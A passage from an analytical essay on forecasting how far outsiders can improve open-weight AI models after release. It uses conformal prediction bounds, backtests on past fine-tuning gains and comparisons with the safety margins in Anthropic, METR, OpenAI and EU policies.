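Suppose a developer is about to release a model that scores 20% on a security test. The log-odds of 20% are −1.39. For an 80% bound from all eleven cases, the rank is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, which rounds up to 10, and the tenth error is 2.67. Adding it gives 1.28, and

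1 / (1 + e^−1.28) = 78%

The developer would then plan for a fine-tune that scores up to 78% within a year. The same shift means very different numbers of points at other starting scores:

| Score at release (%) | With the median error, 1.19 (%) | With the 80% bound, 2.67 (%) | With the 90% bound, 2.99 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 23 | 29 |
| 20 | 45 | 78 | 83 |
| 80 | 93 | 98 | 99 |

The shift has to be added to the release score, because the eleven errors were measured from release scores. If a developer has already fine-tuned its model to 50% in a worst-case test, adding 2.67 to that result would count much of the same improvement twice. To forecast from the worst-case result instead, the developer would need a record of how far outsiders went beyond other developers' worst-case tests, and no such record exists.

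The two bounds in the table are also less reliable than they look because of the number of cases, how they are related and which ones are missing.

### How many cases does a bound need?

The rank rule in step 7 comes from conformal prediction, a method for putting bounds on forecasts without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other shape. It does assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If so, the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. As Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, sets out, the probability that it is no larger than the jth smallest of n earlier errors is

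j / (n + 1)

The largest of n errors is therefore a bound that holds with probability n / (n + 1), and n cases can't support a higher probability. A bound that holds with probability 1 − α needs at least (1 − α) / α cases, which is 9 for 90%, 19 for 95% and 49 for 98%. Eleven cases are too few for a 95% bound, however the errors are spread.

Nine cases are enough for a 90% bound, but the 90% is an average over all possible samples of nine. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, point out that the user has just one sample, and that with few cases the bound's coverage can easily fall below the intended level. They propose stating how likely the bound from that sample is to reach a given coverage.

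When the bound is the largest error in n past cases, Marques's results imply that the chance of it covering less than a share x of future cases is xⁿ. With nine cases, the supposed 90% bound has a 39% chance of covering less than 90% of future cases and a 13% chance of covering less than 80%. To be 95% sure of covering at least 90%, a forecaster needs 29 cases, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

A forecaster who also wants to avoid a bound that is far too high needs more cases. Marques calculates that 90 cases are needed for a 90% chance that coverage falls within five points of 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 as a rough guideline, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. The published record of open-weight fine-tuning is far smaller than that if each released model counts once.

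### Eleven rows, five families

The eleven cases are not exchangeable. Four of them, including DeepSeek's student model, started from Qwen2.5, and three started from Qwen3. Models in one family share much of their pre-training data, so they tend to have the same weaknesses, and a method that fixes a weakness in one model usually works on the others. Three of the security rows also come from one project that used the same kind of training on all three models.

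*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) explains why the rank argument fails if even one family contributes several observations. A case from a new family is then no longer exchangeable with the pool, because some of the pooled cases share a family with each other and the new case shares a family with none of them.

A remedy called hierarchical conformal prediction gives every family the same total weight. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. With K families, each gets a weight of 1 / (K + 1), divided equally among its cases. The remaining 1 / (K + 1) is assigned to the family nobody has seen yet, whose error is treated as infinitely large.

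The table has five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. Each gets a sixth of the weight, so each of the four Qwen2.5 errors counts for 1/24, while the single Qwen3.8 error counts for 1/6.

| Bound | Eleven separate cases | Five weighted families |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.59 |
| 80% | 2.67 | 2.99 |
| 90% | 2.99 | none |

Five families can support at most a 5/6, or 83%, bound, so a 90% bound is no longer possible. For the model that scored 20%, the 80% bound rises from 78% to 83%. Even five may overstate the number of independent cases, because Alibaba trained the base models of all five families. If developers are the independent units, the sample size is one, and the largest error supports only a 50% bound.

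More fine-tunes of the same models would not help much. In one breakdown of 1,346 newly tested models, Zhang and colleagues trace 1,222 to just 17 base models. But their leaderboard data do include 26 base models that had at least ten fine-tunes in one of the four periods. If base models were exchangeable, the best later fine-tune of each would give a forecaster enough cases for a 95% bound. The 26 came from only five developers, so the stricter count, by developer, again allows only an 83% bound. The forecaster would also have to measure each gain from the developer's own post-trained version, not from the base model.

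Mallick and colleagues add a method for updating the bound using the first few observations from a new group. For an open-weight model, these would be the scores of the first fine-tunes, so a forecaster could update the bound a month or two after release, too late for the release decision but still useful to anyone preparing defences. However, the method's guarantee holds only if the size of a group is unrelated to how its members behave. Open-weight models probably violate this condition, since people do more work on models that respond well to training. The guarantee also requires the observations within a group to come from one unchanging distribution, but the later fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were far better than the early ones.

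### Unfinished cases and missing failures

Four of the eleven rows cover less than the full twelve months, because the models from Qwen3.5 onwards came out less than a year before December 2026. Someone may still improve on their best scores within the horizon, so their errors are censored, which means the final error is at least as large as the recorded one, but how much larger is unknown. As an example of the possible scale, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's gain rose from 2.19 after five months to 2.67 after ten.

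Dropping the four unfinished cases would leave seven, all from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but keeping them at their current values makes the quantiles too low. A cautious forecaster could assume that any of the four might end above 2.99, and then 2.99 supports only a 58% quantile (7/12). Shortening the horizon to six months would make more of the cases complete, but the result would be less useful.

Publication bias works in the opposite direction. The table leaves out models that people tried and failed to improve, because nobody publishes those results. Leaving out the failed fine-tunes of a listed model does no harm, because the row records only the best result. Researchers also tend to pick tests on which a model starts badly.

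One check is to add eleven hypothetical models with no gain, which doubles the sample to 22. The median falls from 1.19 to 0.36, but the 90% bound falls only from 2.99 to 2.67. The upper end of the distribution, which matters more for deciding whether a release is safe, is therefore much less sensitive than the middle to missing cases where models did not improve.

### Would the record before 2025 have covered the reasoning gains?

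A backtest builds the distribution from old cases only and checks it against what happened next. Before January 2025, the record contains three usable open-weight models:

- Code Llama, from which Phind made a fine-tune that scored 73.8% on HumanEval, compared with 53.7% for Meta's best version of the same size, a gain of 0.89.
- Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which the SWE-Gym team had raised to 20.6% by December 2024, a gain of 1.24.
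- GPT-J, on which Toolformer gained between 0.20 and 2.22 on five tests, with a median of 0.90.

Toolformer appeared more than a year after GPT-J, so this sample extends past the twelve-month horizon. If each model is counted once, with GPT-J represented by its median, the largest error is 1.24, and the three cases support a 75% bound. If Toolformer's five tests are counted separately, there are seven rows and the largest error is 2.22. Seven rows would support an 87.5% bound if they were independent.

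The next table shows both bounds for Qwen2.5-32B alongside the scores of the student model that DeepSeek made from it in January 2025. Each test appears twice because two teams measured different starting scores.

| Test | Before distillation (%) | Bound from three models (%) | Bound from seven rows (%) | DeepSeek's student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 40.6 | 64.5 | 72.6 |
| | 26.7 | 55.7 | 77.0 | 72.6 |
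| MATH-500 | 79.4 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 94.3 |
| | 84.0 | 94.8 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.0 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 62.1 |
| | 49.0 | 76.9 | 89.8 | 62.1 |

The distribution from before 2025 fails on competition mathematics but easily covers the science questions. On MATH-500, the student's result was just above or just below the stricter bound, depending on the starting score. The wider bound, calculated by wrongly treating five tests of one model as independent, fails only on AIME with the lower starting score.

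A single failure on AIME is weak evidence against the method, because a correct 75% bound fails a quarter of the time. The stronger reason to doubt the old distribution is that DeepSeek's R1 gave every team a teacher that wrote out its reasoning, and the same training method then produced large gains on models of several sizes. Errors of this sort cluster, so a bound that holds for nine models in ten over a decade could still fail for most of the models released just before a breakthrough.

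Zhang and colleagues' curves provide a larger backtest with a similar result. Their boundaries held up reasonably well on four of six tests and were too low on mathematics. They note that a new kind of training recipe would lead too many models to beat the boundary in a given period, and they treat this as a signal to refit it. Refitting works for monitoring, but it can't help a developer who published the weights in the period before.

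### The 2024 attempt to forecast enhancement gains

In March 2024, before reasoning models existed, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how fast such gains accumulate. They wrote *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. They wanted to know how much a model released in one year would improve with the techniques of later years, which is also the question for an open-weight release.

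They started from the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, added techniques and dates, and converted each CEG to a value for an imagined "average task". Web browsing, for example, had a CEG of about 20 on question answering. They judged that this should count for two-fifths of an average task, which gave 8. They then guessed how much each technique would add to those already in use. A few solved examples in the prompt had a CEG of 26, and step-by-step reasoning had one of 3. They used an exponent of 0.5 to account for the overlap, so the combined CEG was 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45.

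To combine the five categories of technique, they sorted the category totals from the highest, C₀, to the lowest, C₄:

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

Each exponent is 0.6 times the one before, so every further category adds less. The last values in their table, for October 2023, give a total of about 45,000. A line through the totals since 2020 rises about tenfold per year. Replacing 0.6 with other values they considered defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, gives rates from 4 to 40 times per year.

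Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, and mainly concluded that the data were insufficient. Hardly any papers measured several techniques together on one model. The studies used different base models, but the forecast was about a single fixed one. The computing power spent on enhancements had also risen over time, which made the techniques seem to improve faster than they did.

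They could check only one combination. On a question-answering test, LATS, an agent that searches through many attempts, had a CEG of 400 alone and about 1,850 when combined with the simpler ReAct loop, which they had thought LATS made redundant. They recommended running experiments on fixed models and forecasting scores directly instead of CEGs.

Their table can still serve as a second backtest, this time in CEG. It gives separate average-task values for 18 techniques, ranging from 1.5 for majority voting to 30 for InstructGPT, with a median of 5. The rank for a 90% bound is 0.9 × 19, which rounds up to 18, so the bound is the largest value, 30. If the techniques were exchangeable, one more would have allowed a 95% bound.

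On Ho and colleagues' capability index, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is ahead of GPT-4o by the equivalent of about 80 times the training compute, with a range from 40 to nearly 500. That is above the bound of 30 for a single technique. It is also above the tenfold gain that the trend predicts for models released about a year apart, though the top of the forecast range just meets the bottom of the measured one. The comparison is loose because both models are closed and the gap includes everything OpenAI changed between them. Still, like the backtest in log-odds, it suggests that the techniques known by 2024 were a poor guide to how much the next one would add.

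### What to do about new methods

One way to widen the upper tail after a failed backtest is to assume that the eleven errors follow a normal distribution, though eleven related cases cannot confirm that shape. The 95% bound would then be about 3.3, whereas conformal prediction gives no bound at that level. A model that starts at 20% would have a bound of 87%. Widening also makes the bounds less informative, because once almost every model's bound is near the top of the test, the bounds no longer distinguish risky releases from safe ones.

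Giving recent cases more weight makes the distribution adapt faster. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum of the differences between each old case's distribution and the new case's, so less relevant cases should count for less. One option is to multiply the weight by a factor ρ for every step back in time, but this shrinks the effective sample. If ρ is 0.8, all the old cases together weigh at most four times as much as the new one, and no record, however long, supports a bound with coverage above 80%. Weighting also doesn't help on the day a new method appears, because all the old cases become less relevant at once.

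Giving each field its own distribution keeps a breakthrough in one from distorting the bounds for another. This would have made the backtest less alarming for science questions and more alarming for mathematics. Grouping models by what they can already do may be even more useful. DeepSeek's student, which already reasoned at length when it was released, had an error of 0.62, while the two Qwen2.5 models that did not had errors of 2.53 and 2.99. But the largest group in the table has only five cases, so no group is large enough to support a 90% bound. Forecasters who choose the groups after seeing the errors can also make almost any distribution look well behaved.

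Of these remedies, only expert judgement can account for a method that has not yet produced any cases, but its record is mixed. A forecaster in September 2024 who guessed that open models would match o1 would have been within two points on AIME, but experts' predictions of how novices would do in a biology laboratory were more than twenty points too high. Experts can also start from a forecast of the best models overall. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tested six methods for this on past data. One that did well predicts a model's Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, from its date, and then its benchmark score from the Elo. The paper gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Such a forecast covers new base models as well as improved old ones, so it is better suited to estimating how good future teachers will be than how much a particular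 student will gain.

Experts probably do best when they have to supply only what the record lacks. Let q be the probability that an important new method arrives within the horizon. Then

P(error above bound) = (1 − q) × P(above bound, old methods) + q × P(above bound, new method)

Suppose past cases give a 10% chance of exceeding the bound with existing methods. Experts put the chance that a new method appears, q, at 30%, and the chance of exceeding the bound if one does at 60%. The total chance of exceeding the bound is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%, so the 90% bound is actually a 75% bound. The developer can then raise the bound or accept the larger risk. If it publishes both expert estimates before release, others can later check them against what happened.

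## Are the safety margins in use as large as the errors measured?

A developer can allow for forecast errors by acting at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous. Suppose it considers a model dangerous at 50% on a security test and withholds any model that scores above 30%. Its safety margin is 20 points, or 0.85 in log-odds. A model released at 30% stays below the dangerous level only if outsiders improve it by less than this margin. The margin would have covered only three of the eleven gains used to build the distribution of forecast errors.

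### Where the published numbers came from

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers test a model with the best available enhancements, treat the result as a lower bound, and trigger protective measures at a capability level below the one that worries them. A developer could lower the success rate that counts as passing a task, or the number of tasks a model must pass to trigger the measures. They did not say how large this safety margin should be. They cited Anthropic's 2023 rules as an example, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts and triggered a warning once it passed half the tasks.

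They also thought a developer could keep a smaller buffer if it monitored how customers used the model and blocked risky enhancements. Nobody can do this once the weights are published, so by the same reasoning an open-weight release needs a larger buffer than a closed one.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, contained two further allowances. First, Anthropic (2023) placed a model at ASL-3, the first level that called for strict safeguards, if it already had certain dangerous abilities or could gain them through post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. Second, the policy included a 6× buffer in effective compute, which is the amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.

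The evidence for the figure of six was weak. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer and could not predict buffers confidently with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal, but it dropped the number from the policy that month.

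In an example protocol for testing whether AI agents could cause serious harm on their own, METR (2024) took a different approach. It sorted tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering times four times as long as the one before. Adding up an agent's average success rate at every level gives a total, L, which METR converted into a time horizon:

horizon in hours = 4^L / 60

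The evaluator then raises this score to allow for later improvements and compares it with a danger threshold. METR wrote that a decision to open-source a model has to account for fine-tuning that others might do. It did not say how large the allowance should be, but pointed to its own GPT-4 experiment for rough estimates.

That experiment supports only a small allowance. METR put the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much compute to train. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8 points METR gained from its own modest work on scaffolding are equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(8/26), or about 2.

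METR offered one threshold, an agent horizon of one hour, which it called very conservative. Below that, it thought that releasing or using the model, or even scaling it up by a further 4×, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. An agent can cross this threshold quite easily. If a better scaffold added 8 points at every level, L would rise by 0.56 and the horizon would go from 30 minutes to 65. Adding 20 points would multiply the horizon by seven. An evaluator therefore has to compare the threshold with the adjusted horizon, not the one measured at release.

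### Comparing the margins with measured gains

The margins stated in effective compute convert directly into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), as long as the training methods stay the same. To express the 10% pass mark as a margin in log-odds, we have to assume a success rate at which the danger begins. If that rate is 50%, the margin is 2.20.

| Margin | Size | A gain it covers | A gain it does not cover |
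|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6× buffer | CEG of 6 | Minerva's cleaned text on science tests: about 5 | Toolformer on arithmetic: > 20 |
| METR's allowance for a 4× scale-up | CEG of 4 | Chain of thought, second estimate: 1.2 to 2 on most tests | Learning from a stronger teacher: about 10 |
| 10% pass mark, with danger assumed at 50% | 2.20 in log-odds | OpenAegis on CyberGym: 1.19 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on software tasks: 2.67 in ten months |

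The comparison with Toolformer is a little unfair as a test of the 6× buffer. Fine-tuning Toolformer took about 0.1% of the original training compute, so a tester who had thoroughly tried every known technique within the 1% limit might have found that gain before applying the buffer. The buffer would then have to cover only techniques that were unknown or exceeded the limit. But a new technique can be worth much more than a factor of six. OpenAI's o3 was ahead of GPT-4o by the equivalent of about 80 times the training compute, and a factor of six covers only two-fifths of that on a logarithmic scale.

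The pass mark does somewhat better, since a margin of 2.20 would have covered seven of the eleven gains. That margin depends heavily on the success rate at which danger is assumed to begin. If it is 20%, the margin shrinks to 0.81 and would have covered only three. The conversion is also rough, because the 10% refers to repeated attempts at one task, while the gains are changes in the share of many tasks solved.

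The 1% compute limit would have excluded some of the techniques in the 2023 survey. Learning from a teacher used about 2.5% of the original training compute, and Minerva's fine-tuning used about 10%. For gpt-oss-120b, 1% of the training compute would cost about $95,000 at the rental price in the capture-the-flag experiment, less than a tenth of what OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend. The limit also covered only the best techniques known at the time, so it would not have included distillation from R1 for a model released four months before R1 existed.

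Anthropic designed its buffer for models that it would test again. Its 2023 policy required it to repeat its tests after at most three months of post-training improvements. Lifland and colleagues tentatively estimated that such improvements grow tenfold a year. At that rate, they would use up a factor of 1.8 in three months and the whole 6× buffer in about nine months (six to sixteen across their range of estimates). Published weights remain available for much longer, and the developer can't recall them after a later test.

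### Current policies mostly use words

In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it dropped its numerical buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer confidently, and because specific methods could quickly go out of date. From October 2024, it required its testers to match the effort expected of real adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would affect the results.

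Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026 and was still in force in early December, according to Anthropic. It contains no numerical margin. For each dangerous ability, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. For biological weapons, the argument has to cover theft of the weights and, at the higher of two danger levels, changes the thieves might make to them. The policy does not cover a developer's decision to publish its weights, which would give everyone the access that thieves would gain.

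OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also defines its danger levels in words. Wallace and colleagues describe rating a model as a holistic process that considers threat models and safeguards as well as test scores. OpenAI applied the framework to its open-weight model gpt-oss by fine-tuning it and then judging the result. But its thresholds for a High rating are secret, so nobody outside the company can calculate the margin.

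The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires a safety margin but doesn't set its size. Companies that sign the code must allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that don't draw out a model's full ability, and for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. To meet the last requirement, a company needs a record of past forecast errors, which hardly any developer has published.

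Developers have some reason to describe a margin in words, because a precise figure with little evidence behind it can give false confidence. But outsiders can't check a margin described that way. They can only disagree about whether the argument for it is strong, whereas they could show that a margin of 6× was too small for a particular gain. A developer could publish a provisional number with the cases behind it, and revise it as more cases are recorded.

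### What a wide margin would cost

A margin large enough for most of the measured gains would block many releases. Suppose a score of 50% on some test marks the start of danger. A developer who wants to keep the best later fine-tune below that score can release a model that scores up to 23% if it allows for the median gain of 1.19, but only up to 6.5% if it allows for the 80% bound of 2.67. These limits come from only eleven cases, mostly on tests with a lot of room for improvement, so they may be too strict for other tests.

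Blocking those releases would also mean losing the benefits of open weights. Casper and colleagues point out that open weights allow more research and testing and spread control of AI more widely. R1's release, for example, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another gives up these benefits and prevents little harm.

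A release can be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists, or by its absolute risk, the total danger from what people could do with it. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had given it for earlier releases, because the company could do so little after publishing the weights. That is also a reason for a wide safety margin on absolute risk, since a developer cannot widen the margin after release if it proves too narrow.

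Which argument is stronger depends on how good the existing alternative is. If a rival open model reaches the same score after the same fine-tuning, the new release probably adds little. Comparing scores at release isn't enough to establish this, because similar training can improve some models far more than others. OpenAI erred on the side of caution by comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with unmodified rivals, but a developer that compared two unmodified models could underestimate how much its release adds.

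Anthropic's position on marginal risk has shifted. In 2023, it measured a model's danger against search engines, textbooks and other existing sources. It excluded other companies' language models from that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", so a competitor releasing a dangerous model did not make the same danger acceptable in its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

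The 2026 policy no longer commits Anthropic to meeting its recommended safety standard regardless of what others do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional commitment "massive". Anthropic still promises to report absolute risk even when its own models add little to it. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report if a decision to proceed relies heavily on marginal risk.

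### How small steps add up

Comparing each release only with the best existing open model can let small increases add up to a dangerous level, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 50%, the best open model scores 20%, and developers allow any release that adds no more than 3 points. If each new model adds the full 3 points, the first scores 23%, the second 26%, and the tenth 50%, and all ten pass the test.

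Fine-tuning by outsiders speeds this up. If outsiders add 5 points to each model before the next one comes out, and developers count those fine-tunes as existing open models, the best available score rises by 8 points per release. A fine-tune of the fourth release then reaches 52%. Developers are then using improvements that a safety margin should have guarded against to help justify releasing the next model.

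Wallace and colleagues raise this concern in OpenAI's own study, warning that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High, or even the framework's higher danger level, Critical, without any clear jump. They say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They also expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

One solution is to keep the baseline constant. The baseline for Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is what a team could achieve with only the best AI models of 2023, so later releases by competitors cannot raise it. In the example, if developers kept comparing new models with the original 20%, the second release would already exceed the 3-point allowance. But a constant baseline eventually blocks models that add almost nothing to what people can already download.

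Using both standards would solve part of the problem. A developer would estimate how far outsiders could improve its model and check that the improved model stayed below a fixed danger level. It would use the marginal comparison only to decide whether a release below that level was worthwhile. The two standards would still conflict once somebody else had published a model above the danger level, because Anthropic's 2023 rule would forbid releasing another and a purely marginal test would allow it.

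Developers can also learn more before publishing a model's weights by using staged deployment, which Casper and colleagues list among the available safeguards. The developer gives people limited access first and publishes the weights later. Outsiders found 60% of the eventual gain on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B within five months of its release. A similar period of hosted access, with fine-tuning allowed, might have revealed much of that improvement while Alibaba could still change its plans. It would probably have revealed less than the open release did, because hosted services restrict how people can train a model, as METR found with GPT-4.
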